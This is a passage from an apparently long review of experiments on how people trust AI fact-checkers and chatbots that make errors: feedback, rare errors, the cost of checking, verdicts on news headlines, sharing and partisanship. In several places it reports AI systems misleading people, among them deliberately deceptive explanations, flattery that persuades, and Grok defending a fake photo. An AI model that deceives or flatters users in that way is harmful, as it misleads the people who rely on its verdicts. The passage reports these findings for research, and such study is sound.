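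The weak response may still have been sensible, because ten demonstrations are not much evidence and participants already had opinions about AI. The bids match those of a person who treated their existing opinion as equivalent to 23 earlier attempts, 38% of them successful, and then added the ten new results. A dislike of risk would also lower the bids.

Participants also had to write their own prompts for the new diagrams, and may have doubted that they could write them well. If they expected their prompts to be good enough only 60% of the time, the break-even bids would be $0.27, $0.21 and $0.15. The group that saw one error would then have bid exactly the right amount, and the group that saw five would have bid too much, which would indicate over-reliance on the worst tool. With or without this assumption, bids changed less than the error rate implied.

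Earlier research on simpler algorithms found that people often abandon them after seeing even minor mistakes, a reaction known as algorithm aversion. In this experiment, though, people still paid to use the tool after watching it fail half the time.

The kind of error mattered less than Anthis and colleagues expected. They thought that failures on simple diagrams would put people off more than failures on complex ones, but the mean bids were $0.23 for simple diagrams and $0.25 for complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. However, when all five errors were on simple diagrams, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid about 9 cents less than people who followed AI closely. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

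A fact-checker's users would probably adjust to its error rate even less. Anyone can see whether a diagram matches a sketch, but readers usually can't tell that a verdict on a news story is false just by reading it.

### Finding out which answers were wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much people rely on a language model when they do not find out whether it was right. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. Students in a preliminary test got 47% of the questions right, about what they would have got by guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half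 the time or never, depending on the group. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much participants still relied on the model.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a model with a perfect record 67% of the time and a model that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive without feedback, so the apparent preference for the inaccurate one is probably noise.

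Reliance also tended to start high and fall after errors. If chatbot users behave the same way, someone who never discovers an error will keep relying on the chatbot about as much as they did at first, whatever its error rate. Initial reliance was higher for machines than for people. In an experiment that compared the two, participants followed advice from language models 83% of the time and from humans 65% of the time, and a good record increased reliance on the models more.

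A good record can also make a later error more persuasive. In the first experiment, the model sometimes argued for the wrong answer in the fifth conversation. When it did, participants whose first four conversations had been accurate moved about 46 points towards the wrong answer on the study's measure of confidence, compared with about 23 points for those whose model had been right half the time. Both figures are rough because the groups had only 24 and 21 people, but a wrong answer after four accurate ones is much closer to ordinary use than a model that is always wrong.

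The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers told the model which answer to argue for. A chatbot that hallucinates usually states its error once without arguing for it, although Grok defended the fake Musk photo at some length when pressed. The participants could also barely answer the questions themselves, so they were poorly placed to judge the advice. Jones and colleagues cite earlier work in which people adapted to a bad human adviser without feedback, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much worse than their own. A nurse might notice a chatbot's medical errors in the same way, but a patient would need someone to point them out.

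Telling people the error rate in advance can replace some of the missing feedback. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, used transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. GPT-4, then a leading model, picked the real person 56% of the time, against 33% for a random guess. The researchers sorted the transcripts so that GPT-4 was right on one, two or three out of five. Participants guessed, saw GPT-4's guess, and could then switch. Only some knew how accurate GPT-4 was.

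Participants who had the 20% accurate adviser and didn't know its accuracy did worse than they had on their own. Those who knew its accuracy relied on the adviser less and avoided this decline. With the 60% accurate adviser, people improved on their own guesses and relied on the AI to a similar degree whether or not they knew its accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues' explanation is that participants assumed the AI was fairly good at the task, so knowing its accuracy changed their behaviour only when the AI was worse than they had assumed.

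Each group read different transcripts, and those in the 20% group were harder because the researchers picked mostly ones GPT-4 got wrong. Participants did worse than chance on them even before seeing any advice. Comparing people who knew the accuracy with people who didn't is fair, because both read the same transcripts, but comparing the three advisers is less reliable.

An accuracy of 20% is also unusually easy to act on, because it is worse than guessing and users can sensibly ignore the adviser. It is less clear what users should do differently on learning that a fact-checker is right 93% of the time rather than 98%, and they may well act the same way in both cases.

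### Errors that people notice

Ordinary users rarely get feedback or a relevant accuracy figure, so they have to judge a checker by the errors they notice. If they notice a third of its errors, a checker that is wrong 9% of the time will seem to be wrong 3% of the time, and their trust could be too high even if it exactly matched the errors they noticed.

The survey by Ryser and colleagues gives some idea of how many errors go unnoticed. They questioned 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. Among those who used language models, 68% said they had come across a hallucination, 18% said they had not, and 14% weren't sure. One respondent who wasn't sure wrote that they hadn't noticed any but couldn't rule it out. The same applies to the 18% who said they had never come across one, since they too could have missed errors.

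Of the respondents, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor drop and 31% a significant one. Some people in this last group appear to have lost their trust while filling in the survey, which included an example of a hallucination. One had used ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts and now wondered whether to stop using it altogether, although the quality of those summaries had not changed.

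People notice some errors more easily than others. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of genuine answers from GPT-3.5, an older model, and versions containing minor or major hallucinations. When they saw no warning, participants rated genuine answers 3.98 out of 5 on average, minor hallucinations 3.29 and major ones 2.56. They could tell the difference to some extent, but on average they still rated minor hallucinations above the middle of the scale.

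The difference between the error rate users notice and the true error rate may matter more as models improve. If developers remove glaring errors first, the errors that remain will be the small ones that people tend to accept, such as a wrong date in an otherwise accurate summary. The noticed rate would then fall faster than the true rate, and trust could rise more than the improvement justified. This is a guess about how models will improve, and ratings of a single model can't confirm it.

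Trust can also change when the error rate stays the same. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave 196 students 30 difficult quiz questions. Some worked alone, while others had a simulated chatbot that was right on 21 questions and hallucinated on nine. For example, it said that an imaginary Italian immigrant, rather than the architect Julia Morgan, designed Hearst Castle. Each hallucination matched one of the four possible answers, so the researchers could see who had accepted it. Roughly half of the chatbot's users got answers in a neutral tone, and the others got the same answers with polite phrases such as "with respect".

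Pak and colleagues measured sensitivity, which is how well a person distinguishes wrong answers from right ones, separately from response bias, which is how readily the person accepts answers. A simple count of mistakes would mix the two. For example, a student who rejected every answer would catch every hallucination but have no sensitivity. Students with the polite chatbot had modestly higher sensitivity and accepted its answers less readily.

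Politeness may not be the whole reason. Pak and colleagues used chatbots to rewrite the neutral answers, and the polite version of the Hearst Castle hallucination ended by suggesting further inquiry. A student could have taken that as a hint that something was wrong.

Other features of style have had the opposite effect. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when it was wrong. A developer could therefore raise or lower trust in a fact-checker without changing its verdicts.

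### When errors become rare

Most of these systems were wrong far more often than a good fact-checker would be. When a system is rarely wrong, people may stop noticing the errors that remain. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in airport baggage screening and radiology, where people miss a larger share of weapons or tumours when these are rare. This is known as the low-prevalence effect.

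Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, found the prevalence effect in a driving task. Participants watched dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether they had seen a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road. Their miss rate was more than twice as high when 4% of the clips contained a hazard as when half did, and it rose further when only 1% did. The miss rate stayed high when participants could correct accidental responses, and telling them about the effect beforehand did not eliminate the effect.

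In Pak and colleagues' terms, this is a change in response bias rather than sensitivity. The drivers could still see hazards as well as before, but they needed stronger evidence to report one. This is reasonable, because when almost every clip is safe, an ambiguous clip is probably safe too. Likewise, when almost every claim is true, a flag from a fact-checker is probably a false alarm. Someone reading the verdicts of a very accurate checker might similarly assume that a slightly odd verdict is probably right. They will usually be correct, but they will miss some errors by assuming this.

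The effect can be large. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones.

Epping and colleagues combined the judgements of seven students by majority vote, and in this condition the group missed even more cancerous cells than the average student did. Voting works when each person is more likely to be right than wrong, but when most people tend to make the same mistake, the group makes it more often than one person would. Several editors reviewing the same AI verdicts could all miss the same error, and their agreement would make the verdict look safer than it was.

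The effect may not appear among ordinary chatbot users, because it seems to depend on people knowing that errors are rare. In the driving experiments, it depended on feedback after every clip. Kosovicheva and colleagues also describe research on coloured patches that found the reverse when participants had no feedback. As blue patches became rarer, people began to call ambiguous patches blue. The students who sorted blood cells also had no feedback during the main task, but the researchers told them the share of cancerous cells before each block of images.

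A hospital that audits its chatbot and tells its staff that 2% of answers are wrong would therefore be fairly close to the conditions that produce the effect. A reader at home gets no audit. If they never seem to find an error, they might stop looking, or they might become stricter and start to count a rounded figure as a mistake.

Feedback can also reduce the effect. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images, giving workers feedback on some images with known answers. About 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Workers missed fewer of these when half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells than when 20% did. A newsroom could try something similar by mixing known errors into a checker's verdicts, though it would have to make sure none were published.

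### What vigilance costs

People may also stop checking an AI system because it is no longer worth their effort. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's explanation of a model by the economists Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, the more reliable the system becomes, the more an organisation has to pay people to keep checking it. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

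A simplified version shows why. Suppose an editor earns a bonus whenever the final verdict on a claim is correct. Checking the AI's verdict takes effort that the editor values at *c*, and always reveals an error if there is one. If the AI is wrong with probability *e*, checking raises the editor's chance of earning the bonus by *e*. A bonus of *B* therefore makes checking worthwhile only if *eB* is at least *c*, or in other words if

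*B* ≥ *c*/*e*.

If checking costs the editor $1 of effort, the bonus has to be at least $10 per claim when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and at least $100 when it is wrong 1% of the time. An editor on a smaller bonus does better by approving everything. This assumes that the employer sees only whether the verdict was correct. An employer who could observe the checking could pay for it directly, but it is hard to tell whether someone has read a source carefully or just opened it.

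Bastani and Cachon conclude that some organisations may reasonably delay adopting better AI, accept its occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. They also point to a more hopeful option, a system with predictable weaknesses. If editors know that a checker is excellent on official statistics but poor on photographs, they can focus on the photographs. A checker with a low average error rate is much harder to supervise if its errors occur at random.

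The same reasoning applies to readers, though nobody pays them. Checking a verdict is worthwhile when the error rate multiplied by the harm of a mistake is greater than the effort of checking. A reader who stops checking celebrity rumours once a chatbot's error rate falls from 10% to 1% may be making a sound decision.

Some evidence suggests that people relax too much when AI is good. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes a paper in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua proposes that workers with high-quality AI risk "falling asleep at the wheel". *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes the writer Ethan Mollick's account of Dell'Acqua's experiment, in which 181 professional recruiters judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. Mollick says recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. This is a stronger claim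 than that people miss a larger share of rare errors, because it would mean that better AI made the overall results worse.

Even if users miss a larger share of errors when a fact-checker is wrong less often, they don't necessarily believe more wrong verdicts overall. For example, if a fact-checker gives 1,000 verdicts, 10% of them wrong, and users miss 40% of the errors, they believe 40 wrong verdicts. If the error rate falls to 2% and the share of errors that users miss doubles to 80%, they believe 16.

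A more accurate checker could mislead very careful users more often if it led them to check less. The better checker makes only 20 errors, so this can happen only to users who had been missing fewer than 20 of the worse checker's 100 errors. Few casual readers are that careful, but a professional fact-checker who verifies every claim might be, and so is most at risk from relaxing. Greater trust could also harm any user by leading them to ask more dangerous questions. A person who used to ask a chatbot about headlines and now asks it about medication could come to more harm even if the chatbot makes fewer errors.

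None of these experiments gave people language-model fact-checks that were wrong only a few percent of the time, and such an experiment may not exist yet. Anthis and colleagues used error rates no lower than 10%, and their participants judged a diagram tool. In the experiments with hazards and cancerous cells, the targets were rare enough, but spotting them is a different task from suspecting that one sentence in a plausible paragraph about vaccines is false.

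Such an experiment would need many participants. Kosovicheva and colleagues could show each participant 500 clips because each clip took only a moment. At a minute per claim, 500 fact-checks would take more than eight hours. A more practical design would show 1,000 participants 50 verdicts each. At a 2% error rate, that would produce about 1,000 errors. If the errors fell at random, about 36% of the participants would never see one.

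## Experiments with news headlines

The experiments closest to everyday fact-checking ask people to judge real headlines while seeing a language model's verdict. Two of these experiments gave different results. In one, answers from an early version of ChatGPT did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. In the other, a newer chatbot with web search was usually right, and people's trust moved strongly towards its verdict. The newer chatbot's accuracy explains part of the difference, but the two experiments also measured the chatbots' effects differently.

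### A checker that seldom confirmed true news

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large test. In it, 2,159 US adults saw the same 40 political headlines, half of them true and half false. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. In each group, some saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT's fact-check below each one, some could click a button to see it, and some saw a fact-check written by a person.

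The researchers collected ChatGPT's answers in January 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5 and had no web search. They asked it once about each headline whether it was likely to be true. ChatGPT labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false (90%) and gave uncertain answers on the other two. It labelled only 3 of the 20 true headlines true (15%) and 4 false, and gave uncertain answers on the other 13. The true headlines were more recent than the false ones, so the model's training data was less likely to cover those stories. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which used the same data to study ways of combining people's judgements with a model's, counts uncertain answers as wrong and reports 52% accuracy for ChatGPT.

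The main outcome was discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. A person who believes 14 of the 20 true headlines (70%) and 6 of the 20 false ones (30%) scores 40 points. People who had to see ChatGPT's answers scored 4.5 points lower than people who saw only headlines. The margin of error ran from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 0.9, so the difference could be due to chance, but a sizeable benefit is unlikely. The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points.

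The effect of ChatGPT's answers on readers' belief in headlines depended on the verdict. Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT labeled false fell by 12.75 percentage points. Belief in false headlines rose by 9.12 points when ChatGPT gave an unsure answer, although this figure comes from only two headlines. The unsure answers often began with a statement that the claim was possible, which some readers may have taken as mild support.

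The paper's supplement lists the estimated changes, in percentage points, for all five combinations of headline and verdict, compared with people who saw no fact-check. These estimates adjust for age and education, so they differ slightly from the simple averages above.

| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
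| True | True | 3 | +4.8 | +9.1 |
| True | Unsure | 13 | +1.2 | +4.5 |
| True | False | 4 | −12.0 | +1.5 |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.8 | +7.8 |
| False | False | 18 | +2.9 | +4.7 |

Weighting these estimates by the number of headlines shows where the 4.5 points came from. Belief in true headlines fell by only about 0.9 points on average, because ChatGPT wrongly flagged just four of them. Belief in false headlines rose by about 3.6 points, mostly from the 18 headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. DeVerna and colleagues left the increase for those 18 headlines out of their main text because the simple averages did not confirm it, and it may well be noise. Still, there is no sign that correct warnings lowered belief, as they should have.

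The human fact-checks hardly lowered belief in false headlines either. Nearly all of their benefit came from true headlines, where belief rose by 15.6 points. One reason is that they confirmed all 20 true headlines, while ChatGPT confirmed only three. But belief in those three rose by only about 5 points, so ChatGPT would still have been far behind if it had confirmed every true headline to the same effect. People already believed those three more than the other true headlines, which left less room for a rise. The human fact-checks also opened with a plain statement that the claim was true or false, then described the publisher's reputation.

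The comparison with human fact-checks is less reliable than the others because participants were not randomly assigned to see a human fact-check or none. DeVerna and colleagues added the human fact-check groups at the request of reviewers and recruited them in 2024, a year after the other participants.

As a group, participants who could click a button to see ChatGPT's answers believed almost exactly as many false headlines as people who saw no answers. Within that group, participants were 29 percentage points more likely to believe a false headline that ChatGPT had correctly called false when they had clicked to see its answer than when they had not. The answers can hardly have caused a gap that large without raising the group's overall belief in false headlines. Participants chose which headlines to check, so more likely they clicked on headlines they already believed, or people who clicked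 often also tended to believe more headlines. The second explanation fits the fact that about half of the participants opened nearly every fact-check and the rest opened only a few.

Outside the laboratory, nearly everyone who consults a chatbot has chosen to. So if a survey found that chatbot users believed more false news than other people, it would not show that chatbots caused the difference.

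### A newer chatbot that was usually right

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested chatbots built on GPT-5.1 that could search the web. Across two experiments, a total of 705 US adults each rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale. They then had to discuss each headline with a chatbot before rating it again.

The researchers instructed one chatbot to reflect a left-leaning outlook and another to reflect a right-leaning one. The left-leaning chatbot searched outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the right-leaning chatbot searched outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Participants in the first experiment used both chatbots, and those in the second picked one. The left-leaning chatbot correctly judged 88 to 91% of true headlines and 90 to 91% of false ones. The right-leaning chatbot correctly judged 80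 to 86% of true headlines and 85 to 91% of false ones.

These figures probably make the chatbots look better than they are. He and colleagues took the false headlines from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and told the chatbots to cite such sites where possible. The answers to many questions were therefore already online, which would not be true for a rumour that started this morning.

Trust in a headline followed the chatbot's verdict, whether or not the verdict was right. In the first experiment, trust in true headlines rose by 0.93 points on average when the chatbot confirmed them and fell by 0.96 points when it called them false. Trust in false headlines fell by 0.78 points after a correct verdict and rose by 0.45 points after a wrong one.

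The chatbots could also answer "unverifiable". That answer lowered trust in false headlines by 0.49 and 0.66 points in the two experiments. For true headlines, it lowered trust by 0.63 points in the first experiment and raised it by 0.19 in the second. Readers evidently don't treat the answer as neutral, and they may have good reason. When a chatbot searches the news and finds no support for a dramatic story, that is some evidence against the story. But an old model working from memory may answer "unverifiable" only because its training data predates the story.

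### Where benefit and harm cancel

These shifts allow a rough estimate of how accurate a checker has to be before it does more good than harm. Suppose a correct verdict moves trust in the right direction by *g* points on average, and a wrong verdict moves it in the wrong direction by *h* points. If the checker is right a share *a* of the time and never answers "unverifiable", its average effect is

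*ag* − (1 − *a*)*h*.

Benefit and harm cancel when this is zero, which happens at

*a* = *h*/(*g* + *h*).

For true headlines in the first experiment, that is 0.96 divided by 1.89, or about 51%. He and colleagues did not make this calculation, but the last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Experiment | Headline | Shift after a correct verdict | Shift after a wrong verdict | Break-even accuracy |
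|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | True | +0.93 | −0.96 | 51% |
| First | False | −0.78 | +0.45 | 37% |
| Second | True | +1.09 | −1.02 | 48% |
| Second | False | −0.85 | +0.27 | 24% |

All four thresholds are far below the accuracy of either chatbot. The thresholds for false headlines are suspiciously low. By this calculation, a checker that tossed a coin would still lower trust in false headlines, although it would be right only half the time and its verdicts would contain no information. Something besides the verdict must have affected people. They may have found it harder to accept a wrong approval because the headline already looked dubious, or thinking about it a second time may have made them more doubtful.

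The calculation also assumes that the shifts would stay the same at any level of accuracy, which nobody has tested. The chatbots in these experiments were right most of the time, and people might respond differently to one that was wrong on half the headlines. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, reliance dropped sharply when people learned a model had been wrong, but not when they had no feedback.

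A general loss of trust might not change the break-even accuracy. If people responded half as strongly to every verdict, *g* and *h* would both halve and the break-even accuracy would stay the same. It would fall if people got better at rejecting mainly the wrong verdicts, and rise if they became suspicious mainly of the right ones.

### Why the two experiments disagree

If the people in the newer experiments had received GPT-3.5's mix of verdicts, their trust would have fallen by 0.46 points for true headlines and 0.75 points for false ones, widening the gap between them by 0.29 points. A checker that was right on 90% of headlines and wrong on the rest would have widened the gap by 1.40 points, so GPT-3.5's poor accuracy would remove about four-fifths of the benefit. These estimates use the shifts in trust from the first experiment and treat "unsure" as "unverifiable".

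The same calculation with the second experiment's shifts gives 0.91 points instead of 1.62, so poor accuracy would remove a little under half. The two estimates differ so much mainly because GPT-3.5 gave uncertain verdicts on 13 of the 20 true headlines, and the "unverifiable" label affected trust in true headlines differently in the two experiments.

Accuracy therefore probably explains much of the disagreement. But GPT-3.5 was very good at flagging false headlines, so it should still have reduced belief in them. DeVerna and colleagues found no such reduction.

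The design of the experiments may explain the rest. DeVerna and colleagues compared separate groups of people, who each judged a headline once with a yes or no. In the study by He and colleagues, the same people rated the same headline twice, on a scale that registers small changes. Someone whose trust drops from 4 to 3 might still answer yes when asked whether they believe the headline. People who have just rated a headline and had a compulsory conversation about it may also guess, when asked to rate it again, that the researchers expect a change.

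The newer experiments had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so it is unclear how much the ratings would have changed anyway. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), beliefs moved towards the truth by an average of 0.35 points when people got messages from a language model and by 0.1 points when they did not, so more than a quarter of the apparent effect would have occurred without the messages.

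If rating a headline a second time moved trust by 0.1 points in the right direction on its own in the first of the newer experiments, the break-even accuracy would rise from 51% to 56% for true headlines and from 37% to 45% for false ones, still well below the chatbots' accuracy. A second rating also can't explain why trust in true headlines rose by nearly a point after one verdict and fell by nearly a point after the other. The verdicts clearly had an effect, though its exact size is uncertain.

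He and colleagues offer three reasons for the disagreement. The experiment with the older ChatGPT gave it no web search or special instructions for fact-checking, used headlines that varied more in age, and showed participants a fixed answer instead of letting them have a conversation. DeVerna made a similar point in the PsyPost article *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines study finds*, calling the version of ChatGPT in the experiment "now outdated". An experiment that randomly gave people verdicts from an old or a new model, with everything else the same, could separate the effects of model accuracy from those of experimental design.

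### Reading an answer or searching

Both experiments compare using a chatbot with having no help, but most people who wonder about a claim could also search for it. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared chatbot help with search. They gave 80 people 20 claims each, which crowdworkers had written from Wikipedia to fool other readers. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw either GPT-3.5's verdict with a short explanation, or ten Wikipedia passages selected by a retrieval program, which stood in for a search engine.

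On average, people judged 59% of the claims correctly with no help, 74% with the explanation and 73% with the passages. They took about 1 minute per claim with the explanation, compared with 2.5 minutes with the passages.

The averages conceal what happened when GPT-3.5 was wrong, which it was on 22% of the claims.

| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
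|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

When GPT-3.5's explanation was wrong, people did worse than they would have by guessing. They followed about two in three of its wrong verdicts and spent about as long on them as on the right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed which answers needed more thought. They also rejected 13% of its right verdicts. If they had followed GPT-3.5 every time, they would have been right 78% of the time, slightly more often than they were when they also used their own judgement.

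Based on the table, explanations and passages lead to the same overall accuracy when the model is right on about 70% of claims. Above that, explanations lead to higher accuracy. If a better model were right on 95% of claims and people responded to it in the same way, their accuracy would be about 84% with explanations and 78% with passages. This is a rough projection, since the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong were probably harder than the rest. But it suggests why a newer chatbot could help people more on average even if they remain just as poor at catching its mistakes.

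When people did catch a wrong explanation, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. One claim stated that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called this false but gave details that supported it, and a participant noticed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. A more capable model will probably contradict itself less often, which would remove this clue. Si and colleagues also tried showing arguments for both sides, which reduced over-reliance but lowered accuracy when the original explanation was right.

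*CANDY* (2025) reports a similar comparison with GPT-4o, a later model, on 140 questions about Chinese misinformation. People at four levels of education checked the claims with web search, GPT-4o or both. On claims from before November 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ended, people with GPT-4o scored an average of about 83% across the four levels, against 78% for people with web search. On later claims, the gap shrank to about one percentage point (78.4% against 77.5%). According to the paper's text, people in every group did better with GPT-4o than with web search, but its figures show web search slightly ahead in two of the eight comparisons.

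People did best with both GPT-4o and web search, averaging about 85% on the older claims and 82% on the newer ones. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, by contrast, adding Wikipedia passages to GPT-3.5's explanations did not clearly improve results. GPT-3.5 had written its explanations from those same passages, so the passages added little new information.

People may also learn less from a quick answer. After talking to a model about real and fake news items, participants in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) believed less misinformation but gained no lasting skill at recognising it themselves.

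### Wrong verdicts with reasons attached

GPT-3.5's explanations combined a verdict with reasons, so those results can't show which of the two misled people. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing*. About half of their 1,192 participants judged news headlines, and the others judged trivia. Participants rated each statement from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw feedback from an AI system and could then revise their rating. Some saw only a verdict, and others also saw a reason for it. Roughly half of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

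A wrong verdict given without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a reason increased these effects by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points respectively, or more than 40% each.

Danry and colleagues produced the deceptive reasons by giving GPT-3, an older model, a true headline followed by "This is FALSE because..." and letting it finish the sentence, or by doing the reverse with a false headline. A chatbot that reaches a wrong verdict by mistake and then explains it is doing much the same thing, so the results are also relevant to ordinary hallucinations. But they kept only the better explanations, and no chatbot in normal use gives wrong verdicts on half of all headlines.

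The researchers also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that false explanations may be more novel or stir more emotion, as false news often does. A simpler possible explanation is that honest feedback often agrees with what a person already thinks, which leaves little to revise, while deceptive feedback more often contradicts it. The researchers did not originally plan this comparison, so the evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence for the effect of adding reasons.

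Few personal traits protected people from deceptive feedback. Participants who scored well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were not significantly less affected by it. Those who thought they knew a headline's topic well were slightly more likely to believe a false headline when it came with a deceptive explanation. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more after a wrong verdict with no explanation, but this trust made no further difference when the verdict came with one. A persuasive explanation may affect people who distrust AI about as much as those who trust it.

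The logic of the explanation did help. Some explanations gave reasons that would not have supported the verdict even if true, and these lowered belief ratings for false headlines by 0.35 points compared with logically sound explanations. Even readers who know nothing about the story can check whether a reason, if true, would support the verdict.

### Harm to belief in true news

In every experiment that measured both, wrong verdicts changed trust in true headlines more than trust in false ones. In the first experiment by He and colleagues, wrongly flagging a true headline lowered trust in it about twice as much as wrongly approving a false headline raised trust in that one. The ratio was nearly four in their second experiment, and about 2.4 for bare verdicts in the experiment by Danry and colleagues. One likely reason is that people trust true headlines more to begin with, so their trust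 has further to fall. Earlier experiments found that ordinary warning labels, when applied by mistake, also reduced belief in accurate news, which researchers call the tainted truth effect.

The meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) describes a scepticism bias, in which people doubt true news more than they accept false news, even before a checker intervenes. The bias was stronger for headlines shown with a picture and an opening sentence, the format that DeVerna and colleagues used, than for headlines alone. It did not differ significantly between political news, COVID-19 news and other topics. A checker can therefore help a lot by confirming true stories, but flagging them reinforces a mistake people already tend to make.

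The problem is worse because most news that people read is true. Suppose a checker judges 1,000 headlines, 100 of them false, and is wrong about 10% of the true headlines and 10% of the false ones. It will flag 90 true headlines as false and approve 10 false ones. If trust shifted as it did in the first experiment by He and colleagues, the wrong flags would lower trust in true news by a total of about 86 points, and the wrong approvals would raise trust in false news by less than 5.

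The same checker would confirm 810 true headlines and add about 753 points of trust, so true news as a whole would still gain. But the gains and losses fall on different stories, so a local paper whose accurate report is among the 90 does not benefit when the chatbot confirms other papers' headlines.

A checker could avoid many wrong flags by answering "unverifiable" when it finds no evidence, but in the first experiment that answer lowered trust in true headlines two-thirds as much as a wrong flag did. Saying plainly that the search found no evidence for or against the headline might do less harm than a label that sounds like a verdict, but these experiments did not compare the two.

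### Sharing

A change in belief need not change what people share, because they share some stories they don't fully believe and don't share many that they do. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, people were 11 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled true, and nearly 10 points more willing to share false ones it had labeled uncertain. Labeling true headlines as false did the most harm to belief but did not make people less willing to share them.

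Averaged over all headlines, ChatGPT's answers raised willingness to share by about 5 points for both true and false ones. This could be due to chance, or any fact-check may make a post look more important or worth discussing. A reader might also share a flagged headline to warn others, but a yes-or-no question about sharing would not reveal that motive. The human fact-checks improved sharing discernment by 9 points, half as much as they improved discernment in belief.

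Labels without a full explanation also affect sharing. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) asked 1,000 people to rate 21 political headlines from 0 to 10 on accuracy and how likely they were to share them. One group saw credibility labels from ChatGPT, which ranged from "accurate" to "inaccurate". Other groups saw media bias ratings from the company GroundNews, the same ratings reversed, or no label.

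Participants' ratings of headlines' accuracy and their willingness to share them rose and fell with ChatGPT's label. On average, the ChatGPT group was also more willing to share headlines than any other group. The numbers of likes and shares, which the researchers varied at random, had no significant effect. This result may not carry over to social media, because many likes from strangers may mean little to people taking a survey.

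Despite the paper's title, ChatGPT did not come first on every measure, as the GroundNews ratings raised average perceived accuracy slightly more. Even the reversed ratings raised it above that of the group with no labels. People may take any label as a sign that someone has checked the story. GroundNews rates political leaning while ChatGPT was rating credibility, so the two sets of ratings are not fully comparable. Hoq and colleagues compared people's ratings with the labels, not with whether the headlines were true, so their results measure reliance and can't show whether anyone's judgement improved.

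### Partisanship

Participants' politics seemed to make little difference to how they responded to ChatGPT. DeVerna and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect of ChatGPT's answers on discernment depended on whether a headline suited the participant's party. In the labelling experiment, people discounted the GroundNews ratings when a headline's politics differed from their own, and the ratings worked less well on conservatives. ChatGPT's labels affected liberals, moderates and conservatives more evenly. Many people seem to regard AI as more neutral than a media organisation.

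He and colleagues put this to a harder test by giving their chatbots an obvious political slant. Most participants noticed the slant, but their trust in the headlines still followed the verdicts of a chatbot from the other side. The main exception was true headlines that were politically distant from the participant. When a chatbot confirmed such a headline, trust in the headline rose less if the participant also saw the chatbot as politically distant, and more if the chatbot seemed closer to the political middle. For false headlines, the chatbot's perceived politics made no significant difference.

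Most liberals and conservatives who could choose a chatbot picked the one that shared their political leaning. In the second experiment, 89% of liberals and three-quarters of moderates chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. People on X have a similar choice, since they can now ask either Grok or Perplexity for a fact-check.

People who choose a like-minded fact-checker can get less accurate answers. The right-leaning chatbot was somewhat less accurate on true headlines, so the conservatives who picked it were more likely to get a wrong or inconclusive answer about accurate news. In that experiment, trust in false headlines fell less when the headline suited the participant's own politics, even though most participants got the correction from a chatbot on their own side.

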